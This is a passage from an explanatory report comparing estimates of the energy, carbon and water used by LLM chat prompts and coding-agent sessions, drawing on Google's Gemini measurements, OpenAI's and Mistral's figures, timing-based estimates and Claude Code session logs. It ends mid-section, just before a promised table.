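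Test prompts also differ from real traffic. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (2025) criticises earlier benchmarks for overlooking the variety of real workloads. It groups requests by input length, output length and batch size to reproduce a more realistic mixture, but only the companies know the real proportions.

ML.ENERGY deliberately excludes idle capacity by discarding every moment when the batch is less than full. Adding the rest of the data centre raises its figure for a Llama 3.1 405B chat answer from 0.21 Wh to between 0.30 and 0.42 Wh. Applying the fleet multiplier of 1.31 from Oviedo and colleagues then gives between 0.39 and 0.55 Wh, although the two adjustments probably overlap a little. A chat answer could therefore use about twice as much energy in a real service as on a test machine.

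## Figures from inside the services: Google, OpenAI and Mistral

Only the company that runs a service can measure the energy its machines use while answering real users and knows how many prompts they answered. OpenAI published its own figures in June 2025, the French company Mistral in July and Google in August. Of the three, only Google gave both a figure in watt-hours and the method behind it.

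### How Google metered Gemini

Elsworth and colleagues began by listing every language model behind the Gemini app, including the supporting models that rank, classify and route prompts. They traced each model to its computing jobs and the machines that ran them. They read each machine's power draw at its power supply, with separate readings for the accelerators and the host. They also recorded how long each machine was assigned to a model, and how much of that time it sat idle. A model's total energy is then the sum, over all its machines and hours, of:

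power × assigned time × PUE

To split the total into parts, they separated out the data centre's overhead and the energy used by idle machines, then divided the rest between accelerators and hosts in proportion to their power. They divided each part by the number of user prompts over the same period, which was at least a day.

The result was 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in May 2025. The table breaks this down and shows the same breakdown for the 10% of Google's data centres that used the least energy per prompt.

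| Part | Average of all data centres | Share of total | Most efficient tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% | 0.10 Wh |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% | 0.04 Wh |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% | 0.01 Wh |
| Sum | 0.24 Wh | | 0.17 Wh |

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh to imitate a benchmark, counting only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Averaging over all data centres multiplies that figure by 1.4, and adding the other equipment multiplies it by a further 1.72. The combined factor of 2.4 is slightly more than the doubling that the allowances for test machines suggested. In the company's own summary, *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Vahdat and Dean (2025) call the narrow figure "an optimistic scenario at best".

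Other companies may need a larger correction, because Google's data centres waste little electricity. Brandt (2026), in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, cites an Uptime Institute survey in which the average PUE was 1.54. At that PUE, the same Gemini prompt would use about 0.34 Wh.

### An average for the model in the middle

Google's median of 0.24 Wh is the average energy per prompt for one model, not the energy of the middle prompt. Google can't meter single prompts, so Elsworth and colleagues calculated this average for each model and ranked the models from lowest to highest. They then counted through the prompts in that order and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt.

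The reported median can jump when traffic moves between models. In an invented example, a large model uses 5 Wh per prompt and answers 60 percent of prompts, and a small one uses 0.25 Wh and answers the rest. The median is 5 Wh. If the shares swap, the median falls twentyfold, to 0.25 Wh, although neither model has become more efficient. The mean falls by less than a third, from 3.1 to 2.15 Wh.

### The 33-fold fall

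Elsworth and colleagues report that the median prompt's energy use fell by a factor of 33 between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of the machines. These multiply to about 32, which is consistent with 33 given rounding.

The fall implies that the median Gemini prompt used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024, nearly three times the 2.9 Wh in the ten-times claim and far more than outside researchers have calculated for an ordinary chat. Either Gemini was unusually inefficient that spring, or a large, energy-intensive model handled the median prompt. Google has not published each model's share of traffic, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 23-fold reduction came from moving people to smaller models.

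Such a move does save energy. Vahdat and Dean describe how Google uses its largest models to train smaller ones, Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite, which can serve bigger batches without slowing down. They also list mixtures of experts, shorter number formats, and speculative decoding as improvements. They don't say how much each contributed, or whether prompts and answers were as long in 2025 as in 2024, though they do say that answers got better.

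Google's newest chips probably explain little of the fall in energy. Vahdat and Dean call the latest generation, Ironwood, 30 times as energy-efficient as Google's first publicly available TPU, but that chip dates from 2018, according to The Heart of Tech's *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. Elsworth and colleagues credit software for the fall.

Carbon emissions per prompt fell further, by a factor of 44. Most of that came from the fall in energy use, and the rest mainly from a drop in the carbon intensity Google assigns to its electricity, from 135 to 94 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

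### Altman's 0.34 Wh

Sam Altman gave OpenAI's figure in a blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, on 10 June 2025. He wrote that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" and about 0.000085 gallons of water (quoted in Willison, 2025). He compared the energy use with that of an oven and a light bulb but did not explain how the figures were calculated.

Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed Altman's figure as a real number to compare with inflated estimates, but noted that many details were missing. Altman did not say whether "average" meant the mean or the median, or which machines he had counted. BGR's *How Much Energy Does Each ChatGPT Prompt Really Use?* points out that he also did not say whether the average covered one model or several.

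The 0.34 Wh figure could change a lot depending on what it covers. If it covers only the accelerators, multiplying it by Google's factor of 1.72 would give about 0.58 Wh. If it covers everything Google counted, it is about 40 percent higher than Google's figure for a median Gemini prompt.

Altman's water figure converts to 0.32 millilitres, or just under a litre per kilowatt-hour. Google's data centres use 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour for cooling, so Altman probably counted only cooling water too.

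The Decoder's *A single ChatGPT query uses as much energy as a Google search* compared Altman's number with Google's 2009 search figure. The ratio is 1.1, or about 8 with Vanderbauwhede's lower estimate for a search. Altman's figure is also close to the 0.3 Wh that Epoch AI had calculated four months earlier. That's encouraging, since Altman had access to OpenAI's own data, but he gave no method, so nobody can tell whether the two figures describe the same thing.

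### Mistral's life-cycle study

Mistral studied the environmental impact of its model Large 2 with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) puts the impact of a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat, at 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent, 45 millilitres of water, and raw materials equivalent to 0.16 milligrams of the metal antimony. These are marginal impacts, meaning what one more answer adds.

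The company reported training separately. It put the model's footprint as of January 2025, after 18 months of use, at 20,400 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, about as much as 18 billion answers of 400 tokens would produce.

A life-cycle assessment follows a product from raw materials onward, so these figures include the manufacture of servers, but they leave out users' devices. Two other consultancies, Resilio and Hubblo, reviewed the study. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* (2025) says this is the first time a major generative AI company has released audited results of this kind.

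Mistral gave no energy figure, and its emissions figure gives only a loose upper limit. If all 1.14 grams of emissions came from electricity at 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, Google's average before it subtracts clean-energy purchases, the answer would take 3.3 Wh. But Mistral says manufacturing accounts for a significant portion of the impacts.

Mistral's reported emissions are about ten times what a calculation from operations gives. Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, according to *Mistral Measures LLM Consumption of Energy, Water, and Materials*. If all of them are active, a 400-token answer takes 98 trillion operations, almost exactly what Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o, so Epoch AI's method gives about 0.3 Wh. At 345 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, that electricity would emit about 0.1 grams. Manufacturing, a dirtier grid and lightly used machines could all contribute to the difference,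 but Mistral did not publish the breakdown needed to explain it.

Mistral called its study a first approximation. It had to estimate what it takes to make a GPU because nobody had published a reliable inventory.

### Whether the three can be compared

| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | not given |
| What one unit is | median text prompt in the Gemini app | "average" ChatGPT query | 400-token answer from Le Chat |
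| What it counts | accelerators, hosts, idle machines, data-centre overhead | not stated | electricity and the manufacture of hardware |
| Carbon | 0.03 g, after clean-energy purchases | not given | 1.14 g, from local grids |
| Water | 0.26 mL, for cooling | 0.32 mL, not stated for what | 45 mL, including manufacturing |
| Outside review | none | none stated | Resilio and Hubblo |

Google's and OpenAI's energy figures are of the same order of magnitude, but the evidence doesn't support a finer comparison. Elsworth and colleagues say Altman's figure can't be compared with others because he didn't give a method.

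Carbon and water are the only measures that both Google and Mistral report. Mistral's carbon figure is about 35 times Google's, but part of the gap comes from the accounting. Google uses the "market-based" method, which credits a company for the clean energy it buys. Mistral uses the "location-based" method, which counts the average emissions of the local grid. Google's paper gives the emissions per kilowatt-hour under both methods, 94 grams market-based and 345 grams location-based. Under the location-based method, the electricity for a Gemini prompt emits 0.083 grams instead of 0.023. Adding 0.010 grams, mostly for hardware, brings the total to about 0.09 grams. Mistral's answer still emits about 12 times as much, and that gap includes differences in models, machines and manufacturing estimates.

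### What Google left out of its figure

Crouse (2025), in *Google Claims One Gemini AI Prompt Uses Five Drops of Water*, reported that academics and researchers supported the transparency of Google's paper. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, was impressed by the paper's detail but also gives the most useful list of its gaps.

Google published the median energy per prompt but not the mean. Elsworth and colleagues favor the median because extreme prompts distort the mean and because those outliers change a lot over time. These reasons support using the median as the headline figure, but they don't explain why Google left out the mean. Google could have calculated it from the numbers it needed to find the median, which were each model's average energy per prompt and its number of prompts. Mytton accepts the median but also wanted the upper percentiles, because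 the most demanding prompts could account for a large part of the load.

The paper also gives no token counts or list of models. The same 0.24 Wh could come from short answers by a large model or long answers by a small one, so nobody can use the figure to test the calculations based on tokens. Mytton notes that the paper doesn't define a prompt exactly either.

The figure covers text prompts in the Gemini app. It excludes images, video, Google's services for software developers, and the AI features in Google Search. Savannah Goodman, who heads Google's Advanced Energy Labs, told reporters that the company was still working on images, video and "deep research", in which a model investigates a subject at length. Crouse also quotes a Google representative as saying that people use the Gemini app very differently from Search. The paper therefore does not support 商傳媒's 2026 claim that an AI Overview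 also uses 0.24 Wh.

Elsworth and colleagues left training to future work. That is reasonable if the question is how much electricity one more prompt uses, because an extra prompt causes no extra training. Epoch AI's 0.6 Wh includes a share of development, so it is not comparable with their 0.24 Wh.

They also left out the network inside the data centre, calling its energy negligible for a text prompt. Mytton points out that they published no number to back this up. Garland and Heneghan allow 10 percent for networking, which would add about 0.02 Wh.

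### Water and carbon

The most prominent objection is that Google's water figure leaves out the water that power plants use to generate the electricity. Google multiplied the energy its machines use by 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average its data centres consume for cooling, and got 0.26 millilitres, or five drops.

PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* quotes Shaolei Ren, a University of California researcher whose earlier water estimates Google's paper discusses, as saying that Google was "hiding the critical information". ITdaily's *Google Juggles Numbers to Minimize Environmental Impact of AI* reports that Ren puts total water use at 50 millilitres per prompt once power plants are included. Google called that research "flawed" and argued that general assumptions are fine for rough estimates but hinder precise benchmarking.

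Ren is right that Google's figure omits the water power plants use, but 50 millilitres is far too high for a Gemini prompt that uses 0.24 Wh. Power plants would have to consume more than 200 litres per kilowatt-hour, about 180 times what the data centre's cooling takes. The 50-millilitre figure comes from an estimate for GPT-3, a much older model, running in Microsoft's data centres. If power plants used 5 litres per kilowatt-hour (an assumed figure), a Gemini prompt would take about 1.5 millilitres in all, which is about six times Google's figure and 3% of Ren's.

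Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, similarly objects that a critical press article accused Google of hiding the true water use without giving a figure, and so left readers to assume something near 50 millilitres. He argues that anyone could have calculated the off-site water use from a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report on American data centres.

The carbon objection is stronger because Google's own numbers support it. TechRadar's *Google reveals just how much energy each Gemini query uses* criticises the paper for reporting only market-based emissions. Mytton thinks that method is defensible for a worldwide fleet, but he wanted the location-based figure too. Using it nearly triples the emissions per prompt, so leaving it out makes Google look better. Neither choice affects the energy figure of 0.24 Wh, so that is the safest of Google's three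 results to use.

### The figures in 2026

By the middle of 2026 Google had not replaced the 0.24 Wh figure on its sustainability pages. *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* still cited the 33-fold fall in energy per prompt between May 2024 and May 2025, and Google added in a footnote that nobody had independently verified the estimates. The May 2025 measurement is weak evidence of how much energy a Gemini prompt uses today, because the figure changed so much in one year and Google has had more than a year of new models since.

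The debate over Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a median prompt has shifted to total consumption. In 2025, The Decoder criticized Google for comparing one prompt to nine seconds of television, because nobody watches for nine seconds and almost nobody sends a single prompt. Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, then reported that the company's electricity demand had grown by 37 percent in 2025. In *Google’s exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*, Joshi (2026) puts the rise at from 31 to 43 terawatt-hours and accuses Google of "efficiency-washing", using gains per unit to play down the total. The rise doesn't contradict the 0.24 Wh figure, because a company can use less energy per prompt and still use more overall, but it makes that figure a poor guide to how much energy Google's AI consumes.

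The dispute over water hasn't progressed either. In November 2026, *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) repeated the objection that Google's figure leaves out the water power plants use.

OpenAI's position has changed little. Its *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), a page for teachers and students last updated in June 2026, calls the 3 Wh figure speculation based on outdated assumptions. The page then cites "independent analysis", although only OpenAI could settle the matter by measuring its own energy use. BGR notes that when GPT-5 replaced the models Altman had been writing about, outside groups estimated that it might use up to 8.6 times as much energy per query as GPT-4, and OpenAI offered no figure of its own.

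Pressure on the companies grew over the year. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026), a Bloomberg story, contrasted the two AI companies with ExxonMobil, which has published sustainability reports for years. On 3 December, the environmental lawyers of ClientEarth and the research group Leitmotiv complained to the UN Human Rights Council about OpenAI. According to Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026), they want the council's experts to say, among other things, what information OpenAI must share.

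Outsiders still depend mostly on estimates for the newest models. *The Energy and Greenhouse Gas Footprint of LLM Inference*, a survey by the vendor Brainpool AI, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish almost no energy data for specific models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group released CLEER, a method for estimating how much energy closed models use per token. According to its *CLEER Dashboard*, the group ran more than 2,400 tests on open models, matched each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it, and estimated the closed model's energy per token from the open models' measured power curves. CLEER gives every model the same number of tokens, so the results don't reflect how long each model's answers tend to be.

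This is a more careful version of the stand-ins that Garland and Heneghan used, but it has the same weakness. Two models with similar observable performance may still run on different chips and with different batch sizes.

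## What users can observe: response times and session logs

Users of a closed model can time its answers, and some coding tools log on the user's computer how many tokens each job processed. Either observation can be used to estimate energy, but only with outside assumptions about the hardware or the energy used per token, because users can't see the model's chips or measure its electricity use.

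### Timing the answers

For *How Hungry is AI?*, Nidhal Jegham of the University of Rhode Island and colleagues estimated the energy use of 30 models from their speed. They took the speeds from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models through the interfaces that software developers use. For each model they had the latency, which is the wait before the first token, and the number of tokens per second after that. They then calculated:

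energy = (output tokens ÷ tokens per second + latency) × one request's share of the server's power × PUE

The term in brackets is the response time, and everything after it is a guess about the provider's machines. For GPT-4o they assumed a server with eight H100 or H200 GPUs and a maximum draw of 10.2 kW, handling eight requests at a time. They also assumed that the GPUs draw 45 to 60 percent of their maximum power and the other parts draw half of theirs. Each request's share is then about 650 watts, or 730 with Microsoft's PUE of 1.12. At 730 watts, their estimate of 0.42 Wh for a short query implies a response time of about two seconds.

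The table gives their estimates in watt-hours for five models at three sizes of query.

| Model | 100 tokens in, 300 out | 1,000 in, 1,000 out | 10,000 in, 1,500 out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.42 | 1.21 | 1.79 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.7 | 20.5 | 30.5 |
| o3 | 7.0 | 21.4 | 39.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 29.0 | 33.6 |

A long query to o3 uses 39.2 Wh, and the user waits more than three minutes. The model is probably reasoning for most of that time before it answers, which would also explain why DeepSeek-R1 uses nearly as much energy for a short query as for a long one.

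### Guesses about batches and chips

The number of requests per batch affects the result most. Jegham and colleagues chose 8 because most models start answering within a second, a delay that earlier studies had linked to batches of 4 to 16. They calculated that going from 4 requests to 8 cuts GPT-4o's energy per query by about 45 percent, and going from 8 to 16 cuts it by another 43 percent. The 0.42 Wh estimate would therefore be about 0.76 Wh with batches of 4 and 0.24 Wh with batches of 16.

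Real batches may be far larger. In the Michigan tests, a single B200 handled 512 chat requests at once. If OpenAI's servers handled 64 requests at once at the same speed, with the GPUs at 70 percent of full power, the short GPT-4o query would use about 0.06 Wh.

A longer wait always raises an energy estimate based on response time, even though larger batches make each user wait longer and use less energy per answer. A provider that uses large batches can therefore look wasteful. Jegham and colleagues' results for Meta's open models suggest that speed can be misleading. Llama 3.3, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 all come in a version with 70 billion parameters, and the study assigns all three the same number of GPUs. Its estimates for a short query are 0.25, 0.64 and 1.10 Wh, respectively.

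Open models also allow a comparison with Oviedo and colleagues' calculations from server benchmarks. Both columns are for answers of about 300 tokens.

| Model | From response times | From server benchmarks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.10 Wh | 0.09 Wh | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.99 Wh | 0.39 Wh | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.51 Wh | 0.63 Wh (for R1, which has the same architecture) | 6 |

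Oviedo and colleagues list the 0.42 Wh figure for GPT-4o as consistent with their range of 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. Given the ratios in the table, this agreement is weak support for the method, since the guesses about GPT-4o may have been luckier.

Jegham and colleagues also used speed to guess which chips OpenAI was using. GPT-4o mini ran more slowly on OpenAI's own service than on Microsoft's, and more slowly than the larger GPT-4o on both. They concluded that OpenAI was running the small model on older A100s, so they estimated the same 0.42 Wh for a short query to either model. They supported this with a statistical test, which found that OpenAI's energy use for longer answers differed from Microsoft's. But the difference was significant whether they assumed A100s or H100s at OpenAI, so the test doesn't show which chips OpenAI used. Larger batches could also have slowed the model down.

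Their figures leave out idle machines, which makes them too low. For the open models, the assumption of small batches evidently outweighs this.

### GPT-5 and the 40 Wh figure

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the University of Rhode Island's AI lab used the same method to estimate the new model's energy use. According to 3DTested's *ChatGPT 5 power consumption could be as much as eight times higher*, the lab estimated that a response of about 1,000 tokens used 18.35 Wh on average and up to 40 Wh. Its estimate for GPT-4 was 2.12 Wh, which gives the much-quoted 8.6-fold increase.

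That ratio depends heavily on the figure for GPT-4. Three months earlier, Jegham and colleagues had estimated that GPT-4 used 6.5 Wh for a 1,000-token answer. With that figure, GPT-5 would use 2.8 times as much energy as GPT-4. The lab may have tested a different version of GPT-4 or used newer speed data, but 3DTested's article does not explain the change.

The lab guessed that GPT-5 ran on H100 or H200 servers at Microsoft, and 3DTested warns that the estimate would be wrong if OpenAI used Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips. The error would come from differences in the server's power and in the number of requests it could handle at once, since the measured response time already reflects the chips' speed.

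At 730 watts per request, 18.35 Wh corresponds to a response time of about 90 seconds. A commenter on the article asked GPT-5 for a story of about 1,000 tokens and received it in 17 seconds, which would correspond to about 3.4 Wh. One timing is weak evidence, but GPT-5's reasoning time before answering can vary widely. Shaolei Ren estimated that its reasoning mode could use five to ten times as much energy for the same answer.

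### How an agent's tokens add up

Response times are of little use for estimating the energy use of agents, which make many model calls for one job. Their session logs are more useful. Couch (2026) reports in *Electricity use of AI coding agents* that when he uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model's input contains about 22,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions before he types anything.

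He then types "Familiarize yourself, please!" The model outputs requests to list the files in a folder and search for others. His laptop runs them and sends back the results, along with the whole conversation so far. The model then outputs requests for more files, and this repeats until it has enough information to write a summary. One short message leads to five or ten long model calls.

Because each call includes everything that came before, the total number of tokens processed grows much faster than the number of calls. Suppose, for illustration, that the input starts at 20,000 tokens and each step adds 1,500. Ten calls then process about 270,000 tokens, and a hundred calls process about 9.4 million, roughly 35 times as many.

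The provider avoids most of the repeated work through cache reads, which reuse the stored results of prefill. A cache read takes less energy than processing the text again, but nobody outside the companies knows how much less.

### Couch's 41 Wh and Hausfather's 600 Wh

Claude Code records the exact number of tokens in each call. Couch found that his median session used 592,439 tokens over 24 calls, of which 5 sent messages he typed and 19 returned tool results.

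To convert tokens to energy, he started from Epoch AI's estimates for long queries to GPT-4o. He assumed that an output token takes five times as much energy as an input token, because Anthropic charges five times as much for it. For Epoch AI's query of 10,000 input tokens and about 530 output tokens, which takes 2.5 Wh, this gives:

2.5 ÷ (0.01 + 5 × 0.00053) = 198 Wh per million input tokens

The same calculation for the 100,000-token query gives about 390 Wh per million input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. Couch used these higher values to be pessimistic. He also used Anthropic's prices to estimate the energy for writing text to the cache (490 Wh per million tokens) and reading it back (39 Wh per million). The median session used an estimated 41 Wh, about 138 times as much as a typical chat query. With the rates from the 10,000-token query, the estimate would be about 21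 Wh.

Seven months later, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather published his own log in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026). Between 31 May and 25 July, he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code. These triggered just over 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. Cache reads made up 96 percent of the tokens, and text written by the model made up 0.4 percent.

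Hausfather converted the tokens to energy with three sets of factors: Couch's, those in an accounting framework from the climate software company Watershed, and those in claude-carbon, a tool that *What's Your AI Footprint?* describes. His best estimate is 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. The best estimate works out to about 150 Wh per prompt, or 12 Wh per model call.

He compares this with a median chat prompt and gets a ratio of about 600. But the 150 Wh is a mean and may be far above his typical prompt. Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* wrongly calls it a median and misprints it as 150 kilowatt-hours, nearly as much as Hausfather estimated for all 1,138 prompts combined.

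Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, nearly 15 times as much as Couch's. It had more than a hundred calls and around ten million tokens, about 17 times as many tokens as Couch's. The number of tokens therefore explains the whole gap in energy use, and since both men took their counts from logs, it reflects a real difference in how they worked. Couch runs two or three agents at a time for programming. Hausfather often had many subagents (agents started by the main one) working on large data analyses.

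It is easy to overcount tokens in session logs. Claude Code writes several lines for one call and repeats the full token count on each, so adding up the lines would have inflated Hausfather's total by a factor of about 2.2. He also found that Claude had doubled an early estimate because his files were stored twice.

### Energy per million tokens

Dividing each estimate by its tokens puts the sessions on a common scale.

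| Estimate | Tokens | Energy | Wh per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch, median session | 592,439 | 41 Wh | 69 |
| Hausfather, median session | about 10 million | about 600 Wh | about 60 |
| Hausfather, eight weeks | 3.2 billion | 170 kWh | 53 |
| Epoch AI, one query with a 100,000-token input | about 100,500 | 40 Wh | about 400 |
| Masley's calculator, one agent session | 100,000 | 459 Wh | 4,590 |

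A third heavy user, writing in *AI and Energy*, estimated about 100 kWh for nearly two billion tokens in a month, or roughly 50 Wh per million tokens. These similar rates only weakly confirm one another, because Hausfather's methods include Couch's factors and both estimates assume that cache reads use about a tenth as much energy as new input.

Hausfather reports that Masley's June 2026 calculator gives about 459 Wh for a 100,000-token session with Claude Opus, Anthropic's large model, which is 66 times Couch's rate. Hausfather attributes the spread among the published estimates to different assumptions about usage, but he does not explain how the calculator works.

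The mix of tokens can't account for all of the difference. Even if all 100,000 tokens were output, which takes the most energy, Couch's factor would give only 195 Wh. More likely, the calculator's 100,000 tokens are the length of the conversation, while the logs count the conversation again each time a call rereads it. A conversation that grew steadily to 100,000 tokens over 150 calls would process about 7.5 million tokens. At Hausfather's 60 Wh per million, that comes to 450 Wh, close to Masley's 459 Wh. The 150 calls are a guess, but a session of that size would be normal for Hausfather. Either way, it would be a mistake to compare Masley's figure with Couch's 41 Wh as if both were for sessions of similar length.

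### What a cache read costs

Nearly all of an agent's tokens are cache reads, so its total energy use depends largely on how much energy each cache read takes. The table shows the size of this effect, in kilowatt-hours, by applying Couch's energy factors to Hausfather's token counts. It treats all tokens except cache reads and output as new text written to the cache.

| Type of token | Tokens | Cache read at 1% of new input | At 10% | At 25% |
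|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 3.07 billion | 12 | 120 | 300 |
| New input | 115 million | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Output | 13 million | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 3.2 billion | 93 | 201 | 381 |

The total changes fourfold over the range that Hausfather considered plausible. He and Couch both use 10 percent, which is Anthropic's price for a cache read relative to new input. The company has not published how much energy a cache read takes. Hausfather also notes that each new output token takes more energy when the stored conversation is long, so some of the energy due to cache reads may be counted under output tokens.

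By his own figures, Couch used about 1,300 Wh on a median day and spent $15 to $20. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 13 cents, less than 1 percent of what he paid. This casts doubt on Hausfather's argument, made to Fast Company Middle East, that prices should roughly follow energy because energy is a large part of the cost of running the models.

Prices could still be a useful guide if they reflect how long each type of token occupies a chip, because energy use also depends on chip time. But companies set prices for commercial reasons too. Couch calls his own assumption "pretty silly" and cites an analysis that found output tokens take about 15 times as much computing as input tokens when lengths are a few thousand tokens. Anthropic's prices imply a ratio of 5.

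Josh You, who wrote Epoch AI's 2025 estimate, suggested a check on Couch's result. Couch's usage works out at about 75 Wh per dollar. If Anthropic used that much electricity for every dollar of its roughly $10 billion in annual revenue, it would need about 85 megawatts for inference. Josh You estimated that it used more than 80 megawatts, which is compatible with Couch's result but is only a minimum. If Anthropic's real use was well above 85 megawatts, either Couch's energy per token is too low or subscribers get more tokens per dollar than the calculation assumes.

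### How much agents vary

Heavy users who publish their logs are unlikely to be typical. Hausfather works at the payments company Stripe and says he uses AI tools more than most people, while Ostrovsky reports that over 90 percent of American AI users use free chatbots. A controlled experiment with coding agents gives better evidence of how much token counts vary between tasks.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, gave eight leading models 500 real software problems and ran each problem four times. On average, an agent's task took 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a single-turn reasoning problem. The conversation that the agent carried forward from step to step accounted for most of the difference.

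When the same model worked on the same problem several times, its largest run typically used about twice as many tokens as its smallest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Success rates rose a little from the smallest run to the next and then levelled off. In the largest runs, agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

Token use also varied by model, with Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaging over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. People could not easily tell which tasks would use many tokens. Of the problems that experts expected a developer to solve in under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent took more tokens than the average problem expected to take over an hour. The models also underestimated their own token use when asked to predict it. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports from its tests that careful wording can substantially reduce an agent's token use on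 some tasks.

Bai and colleagues counted tokens but did not estimate energy. The energy ratio between an agent and a chat is smaller than the token ratio, because most of an agent's tokens are cache reads, which use little energy each. In Hausfather's log, a prompt used nearly 3,000 times as many tokens as a simple chat exchange (about a thousand tokens), but about 600 times as much energy.

The number of tokens an agent uses in a working day is just as uncertain. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* first assumed about 140 million tokens for the equivalent of an eight-hour day, then lowered the estimate to about 10 million based on data on real work with Claude Opus 4.7. Hausfather averaged 57 million tokens a day over eight weeks, including weekends.

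### One message, a hundred calls

The number of prompts roughly indicates how much work a simple chatbot did, but not how much an agent did. Couch's median session used about 8 Wh per message he typed, while Hausfather's prompts averaged 150 Wh. Hausfather describes telling an agent to start 20 subagents for one large job. If each subagent made five calls, that single message would have triggered 100 calls.

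A user can type less and use more energy. The energy per prompt also depends on how the user divides up a job. Someone might guide an agent through a repair with ten short messages or give it the whole job in one. If the agent does the same work either way, the energy per prompt is ten times as high with the single message. Hausfather compares counting prompts to measuring driving by the number of trips.

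Counting calls only partly helps in estimating energy use, because calls also differ in size. Couch's calls averaged about 25,000 tokens and Hausfather's about 230,000, so Hausfather's used about seven times as much energy per call.

Counting only the text the model writes misses most of the work. Oviedo and colleagues suggest approximating an agent's energy from its total output tokens, though they say this leaves out the extra work of calling tools and managing long conversations. They estimate that a long query with 5,000 output tokens uses 3.91 Wh. At that rate, Hausfather's 13 million output tokens would use about 10 kWh, about a seventeenth of the 170 kWh he estimated from all his tokens.

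## Whether per-query figures add up to total electricity use

People often use the ten-times claim to argue that chatbots will strain power grids. A grid has to supply power continuously, so that argument needs a total, which Epoch AI calculated for ChatGPT in early 2025:

1 billion messages a day × 0.3 Wh = 300 million Wh a day

300 million Wh ÷ 24 hours = 12.5 megawatts (MW)

That 12.5 MW is about half the power Epoch AI estimated for training GPT-4o. According to Ostrovsky, AI computing worldwide was drawing tens of gigawatts by mid-2026. If the total was 20 gigawatts (20,000 MW), 12.5 MW would be 1/1,600 of it.

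### Newer message counts

TechRound reports that OpenAI confirmed 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025. At 0.3 Wh each, those prompts would draw an average of about 31 MW.

Usage has grown since. In November 2026, Adam Fry, OpenAI's head of consumer products, said ChatGPT had gone from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in two months. He also put its "search-like" queries at about a fifth of Google's volume (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, 2026). This figure includes any question that makes ChatGPT search the web, but not requests that only involve writing or programming, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

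Google handles roughly 5 trillion searches a year, or 14 billion a day. A fifth of that is 2.7 billion a day, more than the number of prompts ChatGPT received daily in July 2025. The total number of AI queries must now be well above 2.5 billion a day, but even 10 billion a day at 0.3 Wh each would need only 125 MW. The actual power use would probably be higher, because a model that searches the web also has to process the pages it finds.

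### Why a median can't be multiplied up

These sums multiply the energy of a typical query by the number of queries, which leaves out the extra electricity that unusually long queries use. In a simulation by Oviedo and colleagues at Microsoft, the median query used 0.31 Wh, so this method gives 0.31 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day for a billion queries. Adding up the energy of the simulated queries instead gave 0.73 GWh.

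Part of the difference comes from their factor of 1.31 for uneven demand, networking and spare machines. To estimate the effect of uneven demand, they imagined a server whose load varies between 50 and 100 percent over the day. It does 75 percent of the work of a fully loaded server but uses 81 percent of the electricity, so each query takes 1.08 times as much energy. They rounded the networking share up to 10 percent from about 8 percent in an Nvidia reference design.

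Without that allowance, 0.73 GWh for a billion queries comes to a mean of about 0.56 Wh per query, 1.8 times the median. Answer length explains most of this gap. The simulation draws lengths from an exponential distribution, which has many short answers and a few very long ones. Its mean is 1.44 times its median, so a median of 300 tokens goes with a mean of about 430. The rest of the gap probably comes from pooling three models, one of which, DeepSeek-R1, uses about twice as much energy per answer as the pooled median.

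The table shows their scenarios for a billion queries a day, with the simple multiplication for comparison. Long queries have a median answer length of 5,000 tokens, and the efficiency gains are 1.5- to 3-fold.

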